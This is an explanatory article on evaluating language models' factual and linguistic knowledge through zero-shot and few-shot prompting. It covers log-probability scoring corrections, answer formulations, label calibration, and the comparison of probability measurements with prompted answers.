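# Zero-shot and few-shot prompting as tests of what language models know, and the effect of misleading demonstrations

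## What it means to test a language model's knowledge

Zero-shot and few-shot prompting test what a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, has learned. In a zero-shot test, the researcher asks a question without giving any solved examples. In a few-shot test, the researcher first gives a few solved examples, called demonstrations, each pairing an input with an answer. Researchers use both methods to estimate how many facts a model has retained from its training and how well it handles a given task. The scores also depend on how the researcher words the question and grades the answers. Misleading demonstrations, whose answers are wrong or follow a rule that does not hold for the question asked, can make a model miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly. To measure these effects, researchers need some idea of what a language model computes and what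 it would mean for one to know something.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and the full set of probabilities is called the next-token probability distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" a probability of 0.33, and other words lower probabilities. To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the phrase, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77 of coming next.

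The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. For "all the" that gives 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Products of many such numbers become extremely small, so researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, called the log probability. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms the two tokens contribute −0.82 and −0.26, so "all the" has a log probability of −1.08. Values closer to zero mean more probable text. Comparing answers of different lengths fairly requires further choices about how to use these sums.

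The prompt is the text given to a model before it answers. The model answers by repeatedly predicting the next token. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the training text contains many questions followed by their answers, so a correct answer tends to be a probable continuation of a question.

A neural network computes the distribution from the prompt through a series of layers. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that govern the calculation, and these stay fixed while the model answers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones for the next layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, vary with the prompt. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a piece of information in the activations, such as whether an answer in the text is correct. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to activations from an intermediate layer, which gives the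 next-token prediction the model would make if it stopped there.

Language models are usually trained in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A model that has had only this stage is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. Given only a question, it may answer or write another question, since its training text also includes lists of questions. Developers then typically turn the base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on questions with answers and on other instructions, hundreds of thousands of them according to Jurafsky and Martin. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's outputs guide the training.

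Whether a model has been trained further after pretraining affects every test described here. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) report that training on many tasks written as prompts improves zero-shot performance over pretraining alone, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) credits human-feedback training with a similar benefit. Further training can also interfere with a test, because a tuned model given an unfinished passage may continue it plausibly without mentioning the fact the researcher is looking for.

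### One question asked two ways

A zero-shot prompt for a simple fact could read:

> Question: Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? Answer:

The text stops at the point where the answer should begin. A model that has absorbed the fact should give a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin". A few-shot prompt for the same fact puts demonstrations in front:

> Question: Who wrote *A Room of One's Own*? Answer: Virginia Woolf
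>
> Question: Who wrote *The Dream of the Red Chamber*? Answer: Cao Xueqin
>
> Question: Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? Answer:

Neither demonstration mentions Darwin, but together they indicate that the answer should be just an author's name. Only the prompt has changed between the two cases, not the model's weights. Using demonstrations to work out a task in this way is called in-context learning.

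The terms "zero-shot learning" and "few-shot learning" became standard with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown and colleagues tested the model with no demonstrations (zero-shot), with one (one-shot), and with as many as fitted into its 2,048-token window, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). For each question, they drew the demonstrations at random from the task's training set. They wrote that they meant the terms to leave open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it met in training.

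### Three senses of "the model knows"

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) found in *Defining Knowledge* that researchers in the field had used the word "knowledge" somewhat haphazardly. They use it in at least three senses, and a model can know a fact in one sense without knowing it in the others.

In the most common sense, a language model knows a fact if it outputs the fact when asked. An early study, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), treated language models as possible substitutes for databases of facts. By its definition, a model knows where Dante was born if it correctly fills the blank in "Dante was born in ___". A later survey, *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), uses essentially the same definition. The weakness of this definition is that the result depends on wording. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a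 model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged this problem and argued that hand-written sentences measure a lower bound on what a model knows, since other wordings might bring out more facts.

Knowledge can also mean that the model gives the fact a higher probability than the alternatives. The comparison matters because a model may give fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence, true or false. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure this for each question by collecting correct and incorrect candidate answers, pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, and computing the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A value of 1 means every correct answer outranks every incorrect one.

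In another sense, a model knows a fact if a researcher can read it from the model's activations, whatever the model outputs. The same fraction can measure this kind of knowledge, with a probe's scores in place of the model's probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe that takes the model's activations for a question and a candidate answer, and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. They trained it on questions that were not in the test.

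The senses give different results for one of their questions, "Which company produces the Volvo B58?" The B58 is a bus, so the answer is Volvo Buses, and "Volvo" also counts as correct. But BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with about nine billion weights.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
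|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

When asked directly who makes the bus, the model outputs "BMW" about three-quarters of the time. The correct answer, "Volvo Buses", appeared in none of 1,000 sampled answers. The model therefore does not know who makes the bus, if knowing means giving the right answer when asked.

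Ranking answers by probability gives a less settled result, because it depends on which wrong answers are included. The model gives "Volvo" a higher probability than "Stellantis" and "BMW engines", so a test with only those alternatives would count the fact as known. If the test also included "BMW", the model would fail. The correct answer has the higher probability in three of the eight possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

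The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so it orders all eight pairs correctly. However, its score for the correct answer "Volvo Buses" is only 0.465, slightly below even odds. The activations contain enough information to pick the right answer out of this set, but the probe's score for that answer alone doesn't indicate much confidence that it is correct.

Latent knowledge usually means information that a model holds but may not produce when asked in a particular way. The bus example was hand-picked, but the pattern extends further. Gekhman and colleagues report that, across three models with seven to nine billion weights, the probe measured on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best score based on output probabilities.

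Researchers can also look for latent knowledge without examining a model's internals. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall the fact when asked. To test storage, they cut off a Wikipedia passage, typically about 100 words long, just before the answer and have the model complete it. Because tuned models do not reliably continue documents, they also run a version that replaces the last sentence with a question. They count a fact as stored if the model succeeds on either version, and as known only if it succeeds on all four ordinary questions about the fact. These questions vary the wording and swap which part of the fact is given and which is asked for. For example, they ask where Oasis played its first gig, and also which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The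 model succeeds on an item if more than half of its gradable responses are correct.

By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts, yet without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, because passing one test out of two is easier than passing four out of four. The long passage may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that the context does not reveal. Even so, it is risky to treat a wrong answer from a current model as evidence that the model lacks the fact.

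Philosophers' definitions of knowledge often require more than any of these tests measure. Under one definition that Fierro and colleagues adapt to language models, a system that knows a fact must also believe whatever follows from it. They ask whether a model can really know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. Most tests of factual knowledge check only the fact itself.

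### Why researchers choose zero-shot or few-shot tests

Researchers usually use zero-shot testing to measure what a model learned in training, separately from anything it picks up from the prompt. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, left out demonstrations for this reason when they tested whether models understand irony, metaphor and indirect requests, such as a woman pointing at a full bag of garbage and asking her husband whether he is going out. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, give the same reason for their zero-shot tests of figurative language. They add that understanding context is part of language ability itself, so a model should not need to adapt to it as it would to a new task.

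A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, so the model cannot copy an answer or infer a rule from them. But the prompt still gives the model information. The prompts that Hu and colleagues used included task instructions and a numbered list of possible answers. Of their seven models, only GPT-2 had no training beyond next-token prediction. The other six had also been trained to follow instructions, which helps with any test presented as instructions.

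A low zero-shot score is harder to interpret than a high one because the model may lack the knowledge, or the prompt may not have made the task clear. Wang and colleagues note that these two causes can be difficult to tell apart.

A bare question may not make clear to a base model what sort of text should come next. Few-shot testing is meant to make this clearer by adding demonstrations. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person can struggle without an example of the expected format. For example, someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash would not know which columns to include.

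Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, and found that its score depended on the prompt. The passage alone does not indicate that it should end after one more word, so a language model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% with one demonstration in a fill-in-the-blank format, and 86.4% with several demonstrations in that format. Brown and colleagues suggest that the model needed several examples to recognise the pattern.

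Factual questions raise the same issue. On WebQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 14.4% zero-shot to 41.5% few-shot. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it rose only from 64.3% to 71.2%. The demonstrations used other questions, so they probably supplied few of the missing facts. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data. If so, much of the low zero-shot score came from the unfamiliar format, and a researcher who ran only the zero-shot test would have underestimated how much GPT-3 knew.

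## Scoring answers by their log probability

A language model assigns a probability to any text that could follow a prompt, so a researcher can test it on a question without having it write an answer. The researcher supplies a list of candidate answers, computes the log probability of each one as a continuation of the question, and marks the model correct if the right answer scores highest. Many benchmarks, the standard question sets for comparing models, are scored this way. The researcher has to make several decisions when using this method, and these can change which answer scores highest.

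### From token probabilities to a chosen answer

A typical current version comes from Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*. They wrote 1,500 graduate-level mathematics questions with three possible answers each, and tested open models on them zero-shot. For each answer, a program places the answer's text after the question and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens. The model does not choose any of these tokens, because the program supplies them. The sum is the raw score:

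> raw score = log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

The vertical bar means "given". Raimondi and colleagues then divide each answer's raw score by its number of tokens and choose the answer with the highest resulting score. They do this only for models whose probabilities they can read. For closed models such as GPT-5, they have to grade written answers instead.

The division corrects for length. A log probability is never above zero, so every extra token can only lower the sum, and a long answer tends to score worse than a short one. Raimondi and colleagues give the example of "(0,0)" competing with "no stationary points". But the number of tokens depends on how a particular model cuts up words, so many researchers divide by the number of characters:

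> score per character = raw score ÷ number of characters in the answer

Another correction deals with answers that a model rates as probable whatever the question. The researcher computes the answer's log probability after a prompt that contains no question, such as the single word "Answer:". This is the answer's prior log probability, and the researcher subtracts it from the raw score:

> PMI score = raw score − log P(answer | no question)

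Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more probable one thing becomes given another. A PMI score of zero means the question doesn't change the answer's probability.

The three scores can disagree. The following example uses invented numbers for the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Answer | Raw score | Characters | Score per character | Prior | PMI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
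| Sydney | −1.8 | 6 | −0.300 | −9 | 7.2 |
| Canberra | −2.0 | 8 | −0.250 | −12 | 10.0 |
| Melbourne | −2.1 | 9 | −0.233 | −10 | 7.9 |

Sydney has the highest raw score, Melbourne has the highest score per character, and Canberra, the right answer, has the highest PMI score. The same model with the same probabilities is therefore correct under PMI scoring and wrong under the other two methods.

Melbourne wins on score per character because the raw scores are close together and it has the longest name. Canberra wins on PMI because the question raises its probability the most. Its PMI score of 10.0 means that it is about 22,000 times as probable with the question as without it, compared with about 1,300 times for Sydney and 2,700 times for Melbourne. This result depends heavily on the prior. If Canberra's prior were −9.5 instead of −12, its PMI score would be 7.5, and Melbourne would win. Dividing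 by the number of tokens can be just as arbitrary. If the tokenizer split "Canberra" into two tokens and left the other names whole, Canberra would score −1.0 per token and win only because of the split.

### Three metrics

The usual metric is accuracy, the share of questions on which the right answer scores highest. In the example, the model gets 0 with raw scores and 1 with PMI. Accuracy doesn't measure how close the right answer came to scoring highest. If Canberra's raw score rose from −6 to −2 during training while Sydney's stayed at −1.8, the model would still get 0 with raw scores.

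Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compare accuracy with two metrics that register such gradual change:

> probability among the options = exp(right answer's score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the options
>
> absolute probability = exp(right answer's score)

Applying exp to the raw scores reverses the logarithm and gives probabilities of 0.165 for Sydney, 0.135 for Canberra and 0.122 for Melbourne, or about 0.42 in total. The remaining 0.58 or so belongs to continuations that are not on the list. Canberra has 0.32 of the probability among the three options, slightly less than the one-third it would get from a model with no preference.

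Researchers also apply these two metrics to normalised scores, which changes what the numbers mean. With PMI scores, Canberra has 0.85 of the total among the options, but its "absolute probability" is about 22,000, which is not a probability. With per-character scores, its absolute figure is 0.78, a kind of average probability per character of the answer.

Another weakness of absolute probability is that it ignores the wrong answers, which may be more probable than the right one. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, followed eight models through training and compared several scores that take little compute with the accuracy of the models' written answers. On TriviaQA, accuracy at picking the right answer from a list had an average correlation of 0.87 with written accuracy. The summed log probability of the right answers alone had a correlation of −0.58, so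 it tended to fall as written accuracy rose.

### Competition between wordings

The case for PMI scoring comes largely from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). In one of its examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, including "bathtub", which isn't an option but is a much more common answer than "whirlpool bath". Probability given to "bathtub" is not available for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score highest of the four even when the model gives most of its probability to sensible answers. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, where a surface form is one particular wording of an idea.

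Small changes in an answer's wording can greatly change its probability. When Holtzman and colleagues asked GPT-3 why a bar had closed, "it was 3 AM" had a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" had about −20. The second answer was therefore roughly 55 times less probable, although it explains the closing just as well.

PMI subtracts the prior, which is meant to cancel the advantage of common wordings. Holtzman and colleagues found that the models' estimates of an answer's probability varied wildly when no text came before it, so they measured the prior after a short phrase suited to the task. For CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, the phrase was "? the answer is:". On OpenBookQA, which tests school science, the largest GPT-3 model scored 33.2% with raw scores, 43.8% with scores per token and 58.0% with PMI. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, PMI was best or tied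 for best on 62.5% to 87% of the datasets, depending on the model.

PMI did badly on HellaSwag, in which the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. The largest GPT-3 model got 57.6% with raw scores, 77.2% with per-token scores and only 53.5% with PMI. Holtzman and colleagues point out that many of the wrong continuations are on topic but odd in themselves. An odd sentence has a low prior probability, which is useful evidence against it, and PMI removes that evidence.

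Competition between wordings is a less certain explanation for why raw scores do worse. Holtzman and colleagues tested it by reversing the questions in COPA, a dataset of causes and effects. The original questions score different reasons after "The bar closed because". The reversed questions put each reason first and score the same sentence about the bar closing, so no wordings compete. If competition were the main problem, raw scoring should have improved clearly. It improved for four of the eight model sizes, stayed level for one and got worse for three. For the largest GPT-3, raw accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while PMI on the original questions reached 89.2%. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the primary cause, and suggest that the original questions have an advantage because their phrasing is more natural. They may be right, but these figures are weak support for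 their conclusion.

A later paper, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), gives a condition under which competition cannot affect the result. If the strings outside the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two options, reassigning that probability cannot change the winner. The Canberra example does not meet this condition, because Sydney leads Canberra by only 0.03 and strings outside the list hold about 0.58. If slightly more than 0.03 of that went to other wordings of the right answer, such as "It is Canberra", and none to other wordings of Sydney, the model would favour Canberra as the capital while still giving "Sydney" the higher raw score.

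### Choosing a correction

No correction works best on every benchmark. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared raw scores, scores per token, scores per character and PMI on ten benchmarks, using 15 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. For all 15 models, scores per character gave the highest accuracy on HellaSwag, and PMI gave the highest accuracy on OpenBookQA. The paper therefore recommends PMI for three of the benchmarks, scores per character for five, and raw scores for the other two, whose answers need no correction.

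*Prompt Engineering and Calibration for Zero-Shot Commonsense Reasoning* (Ma, 2023) also found that correcting for the prior can help or hurt the same model, depending on the dataset. The correction raised the largest GPT-2 model's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 22.4% to 43.2%, but lowered its accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about practical physical tasks, from 69.6% to 62.2%.

Recent papers still score answers in different ways. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) uses per-character scores on OpenBookQA, where Gu and colleagues recommend PMI, and on three other benchmarks whose answers vary in length. It uses raw scores on the remaining eleven, where the answers are single letters or phrases of similar length. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reports that dividing by characters often works better than dividing by tokens on HellaSwag and PIQA, though the opposite holds for some training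 methods. Researchers who write their own questions can prevent length from favouring any answer by giving all the candidate answers to a question the same number of tokens, as *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) does.

Gu and colleagues chose their rules mainly by looking for the highest accuracy. That is a reasonable way to compare models if every model gets the same rule. It gives weaker evidence of what a single model knows, because a researcher who tries four rules and reports the best result will get a higher score partly by luck. The difference on OpenBookQA is too large and consistent for luck to explain, but where the rules differ by a point or two, the best of the four scores is little evidence of what the model knows.

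### Cloze, multiple-choice and hybrid formulations

The scores so far come from what researchers call the cloze formulation. The prompt contains the question but not the alternatives, and the program scores the full text of each answer. In the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt lists the options with letters, as in a school exam:

> Question: What is the capital of Australia?
>
> A. Sydney
>
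> B. Canberra
>
> C. Melbourne
>
> Answer:

The program then compares the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C". The letters are all the same length, and other wordings of the answer no longer matter. This format also works for questions with an option such as "none of the above", whereas in the cloze formulation the model cannot tell what "the above" refers to. But the model also has to match its answer to the right letter, which is a separate skill from knowing the capital of Australia.

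The hybrid formulation lists the options without letters and scores the full text of each. The model can use the list without having to connect an answer with a symbol.

Small base models often cannot make use of a list of options. Ma tested several models on a hybrid prompt with an added instruction. With it, the largest GPT-2 fell from 69.0% to 51.4% on COPA, where guessing gives 50%, while Flan-T5 XL, a 3-billion-parameter model further trained on instructions, rose from 30.0% to 61.0% on OpenBookQA. According to Gu and colleagues, Brown and colleagues introduced the cloze formulation with GPT-3 because the model performed much better with it.

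The cloze formulation can hide real differences between more capable models. Gu and colleagues collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. On a public leaderboard that used the cloze formulation, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% and Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%. Meta, which developed both models, used the multiple-choice formulation and reported 67.6% and 78.6%, a gap of 11 points. Both sources used 25 demonstrations, so the number of demonstrations does not explain why the gap was larger in Meta's results.

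The higher scores are not necessarily the true ones. A model that sees a list of options can compare them and rule some out, which it cannot do when it scores each answer separately. A model can also get better at choosing letters without improving as much at scoring answer texts. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, training small models to produce the right label made them better at producing labels but did not reliably improve how they ranked the answer texts.

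### Correcting for a preference between labels

Many tests use the same few labels for every question, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for film reviews. A model may favour one label whatever the review says. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the demonstrations or near the end of the prompt, and labels that were common words in the training data. With three Positive demonstrations followed by one Negative, a smaller version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of reviews Negative. On DBpedia, where the model sorts texts into 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

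Zhao and colleagues correct for this by replacing the review with text that has no content, such as "N/A". With two demonstrations in the prompt, one of each label, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive. An unbiased model would give 50%. They divide each label's probability on a real review by its probability on "N/A", and choose the label with the larger result. Suppose a review gets 58% for Positive and 42% for Negative. Dividing gives 0.58 ÷ 0.618 = 0.94 for Positive and 0.42 ÷ 0.382 = 1.10 for Negative, so the corrected answer is Negative. With this correction, a review is labeled Positive only if the model gives Positive a probability above 61.8%.

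They call this contextual calibration because the correction depends on the rest of the prompt. Its purpose differs from that of statistical calibration, which concerns whether a model that is 70% confident is right 70% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for PMI, with "N/A" in place of the missing question, since dividing probabilities is equivalent to subtracting their logarithms.

Zhao and colleagues average the results for "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder token. The correction raised the largest GPT-3's zero-shot accuracy from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBpedia and from 43.9% to 73.9% on a set of news stories. So much of the zero-shot error came from a preference for certain labels, not from an inability to tell the topics apart. The correction matters less when the model already does well. On film reviews with eight demonstrations, accuracy went from 95.6% to 95.3%.

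The method relies on "N/A" being neutral, which it sometimes is not. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match exactly, and the model tends to answer "yes". The correction then treats this as a general preference for "yes" and pushes real cases too far towards "no".

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, calibrate label probabilities without dummy text. For a task with two labels, they compute each label's probability on every question in the dataset and find its median. They count an answer as correct if the right label's probability is above that label's median. This assumes that both labels are equally common. Tasks with more labels need a similar procedure.

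In an invented example, a model gives four film reviews probabilities of 0.60, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.80 of being Positive, but only the last two are positive. With the usual threshold of 0.50, the model labels all four Positive and scores 50%. The median probability is 0.70, and only the two positive reviews are above it. The probabilities for Negative are 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.20, with a median of 0.30, and only the two negative reviews are above it. Calibrated accuracy is therefore 100%.

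Calibrated accuracy measures how well the model's probabilities separate positive reviews from negative ones, not how often the model would produce the right label. The model in the example would write "Positive" every time. The correction also uses information from the whole dataset, which a user asking a single question doesn't have. Calibrated accuracy is a good way to look for knowledge behind a biased output, but it can make a model look more reliable than a user would find it.

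### How much the choices matter together

Qian and colleagues tested how these decisions affect the selection of training data. Developers often train a small model on each candidate collection of text and keep the collection whose model scores best. The researchers used 26 models with 2 billion parameters (weights) each. Each model was trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text, and the models differed only in their training data. The researchers evaluated them on 80 tasks in the four languages at 11 points during training.

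They varied eight parts of the evaluation. Three were the formulation, the normalisation and the metric. Another was whether the prompt contained five demonstrations or none, and another was whether each task used one wording of the prompt or several. Two concerned how to combine tasks: how to average over them, and whether to rescale their scores first. One kind of rescaling corrects for guessing:

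> rescaled score = (score − chance score) ÷ (1 − chance score)

An accuracy of 50% then becomes 0 when there are two options and 0.25 when there are three. The last part applied only to tasks with written answers and covered how the program picks each token.

Two reasonable setups ranked six Norwegian models in nearly opposite orders. Both used five demonstrations and took the best result over several prompt wordings. One used the cloze formulation, raw scores and accuracy, while the other used the multiple-choice formulation, scores per character and absolute probability. They also differed in how they rescaled and averaged the task scores. Kendall's tau between the rankings was −0.6, on a scale from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, which means the setups disagreed about which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs. The model trained on a web collection called MADLAD-400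 came first in one ranking and last in the other, while two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top.

The second setup is less trustworthy for models of this size, because small models often have not learned the multiple-choice format. A model that has learned only that a letter comes next will give each letter a fair amount of probability. It will therefore assign the correct letter a higher absolute probability than a model that has not learned this, even if neither can answer any of the questions. The second ranking may partly reflect familiarity with the format.

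To find which choices give useful results, Qian and colleagues looked for three properties. A model's score should rise as training goes on, the best model should score well above chance relative to the noise, and the ranking of models should stay stable from one point in training to the next. They compared pairs of setups that differed in a single choice and recorded how often each option did better on these criteria. They repeated the analysis with three multilingual models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B) to see whether the results held for larger models.

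| Option | Comparisons won, 2B models | Comparisons won, 7–9B models |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute probability | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze formulation | 76% | 61% |
| Multiple-choice formulation | 20% | 38% |
| Single prompt wording | 37% | 35% |

Several choices gave better results across model sizes. Absolute probability divided by the number of characters remained the best combination overall, although for the small models dividing by characters did better in only 55% of its comparisons. Using several prompt wordings was better than using one, and five demonstrations were better than none. Averaging directly over tasks remained slightly better than averaging within categories first.

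Other results changed with model size. Accuracy became much more useful, mainly because the larger models' accuracy rose more steadily during training. The multiple-choice formulation also improved, and in Norwegian the hybrid formulation did best for the larger models. PMI's main advantage among the small models was in distance from chance, where it won 66% of comparisons, but it won only 17% among the larger models. No method of rescaling was consistently best at either size.

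The comparison between sizes includes only three larger models, which also differ in design and training data, and only the Finnish and Norwegian tasks allowed a comparison of formulations. Qian and colleagues call the differences suggestive. Their criteria also favour metrics that change smoothly, which gives absolute probability an advantage over accuracy and may be why it did so well here. A score can rise steadily through training without measuring what a model knows, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a setup could do well on all three criteria while capturing only a narrow ability. They did not check their scores against written answers to the same questions, and Hangya and colleagues found that an unnormalised version of absolute probability tracked written answers poorly.

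## Reading probabilities compared with asking for an answer

Most people use a language model by asking it a question and reading the reply. Many researchers now test models that way instead of scoring candidate answers by log probability, but the same model can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, use the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" to explain how reading probabilities differs from asking for an answer. The next word should be "are" rather than "is", because the verb agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun, "cabinet". To test whether a model has learned this, a researcher can give it the phrase and compare the probabilities it assigns to "is" and "are". Hu and Levy call this the direct method. Alternatively, the researcher can quote the phrase, ask "What word is most likely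 to come next?" and compare the same two probabilities after the question. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities in both cases, but a real model may not. A researcher can also grade the model's written reply without looking at any probabilities.

Unlike the bare phrase, the question requires the model to apply what it has learned about verb agreement to a quoted sentence and report the result. Hu and Levy call this extra ability metalinguistic judgement. They were responding to researchers who had drawn strong conclusions from such questions. They cite, for example, Dentella and colleagues, who asked GPT-3 whether sentences with rare constructions were grammatical and concluded that it seriously lacked understanding of even common words.

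### Hu and Levy's experiments

Hu and Levy compared the methods on four tasks.

| Task | Test items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a sentence | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" (wings) |
| Choose the more plausible last word | 395 pairs | "The archer released the" (arrow or interview) |
| Judge one sentence at a time | 735 pairs | "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" |
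| Choose the better of two sentences | The same 735 pairs | The same sentences, shown together |

Hu and Levy used the direct method and three question-based prompts on each task, all zero-shot. The first prompt asked a simple question. The second told the model that it was a helpful writing assistant and then gave it an instruction. The third asked a longer question that put more text between the sentence and the place for the answer. For all three prompts, Hu and Levy read the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No", so the model didn't have to write a reply.

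The study tested six models: three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. All six date from before 2023 and are far weaker than current models.

The direct method gave the best result in nearly every comparison, but the smallest Flan-T5 predicted last words best when given the instruction, and the two GPT-3.5 models did relatively well on the longer question when choosing between two words. Hu and Levy also found that the methods tended to agree less on individual items as the task and the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction.

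Part of the direct method's advantage on single sentences comes from how Hu and Levy scored that task. Under the direct method, the model only has to give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Under the question-based prompts, it has to answer "Yes" for the grammatical sentence and "No" for the ungrammatical one, so a model that favours "Yes" for everything scores 50% even if it favours "Yes" more strongly for the grammatical sentences. Showing both sentences together removes this problem, and it raised the question-based scores of every model that performed above chance.

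Hu and Levy chart their English results and give numerical accuracies only for a preliminary test of one GPT-3.5 model in Mandarin, which reversed the English result. When the model chose between two sentences, the direct method scored 0.6 and the question-based prompts scored 0.8. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may be poor at scoring an isolated Chinese sentence, and that the Chinese text in the questions may have helped.

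### Competence and performance

Hu and Levy conclude that failing a question-based test doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. The model may have learned the rule but be unable to report it.

Hu and Levy connect this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker can get a verb wrong without forgetting the rule. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction does not excuse a language model's mistakes. A model always computes the same probabilities from the same text, so it can't recover from an error by taking more time, as a person can. Hu and Levy reply that if the distinction applies to models, competence naturally corresponds to the probabilities a model gives to sentences, and performance to its behaviour when prompted. They add that demonstrations,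 or room to reason before answering, can correct some of a model's errors.

The weakness of this proposal is that sentence probabilities depend on more than grammar, including how common the words are. Comparing two nearly identical sentences removes many of these influences, but a model may still give a correct sentence a low probability because people rarely write that way. The direct method can then miss knowledge that asking the model a question would reveal.

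### Results from newer models

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a case of this kind. The study tested whether language models know which word to stress, using 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 600 million to 35 billion parameters. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

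Every model scored above chance when Pasternak compared the probabilities of the two sentences. The smaller models did significantly worse when asked about the sentences, as expected from Hu and Levy's results. But when the prompt showed both sentences and asked for A or B, the Gemma 4 models with 12, 26 and 31 billion parameters scored much higher than they had on the probability comparison, with at least one of two prompt wordings.

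Pasternak attributes this to models rarely emphasising a word unless the text already contains emphasis, which makes both sentences improbable and the comparison noisy. In a question, the emphasis is already in the prompt and the model only has to choose. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random strings of punctuation, which should be even less like the models' normal output. Probability scores stayed above chance but fell proportionally more than the A-or-B scores. The A-or-B question did significantly better in more than twice as many cases as with the usual markers.

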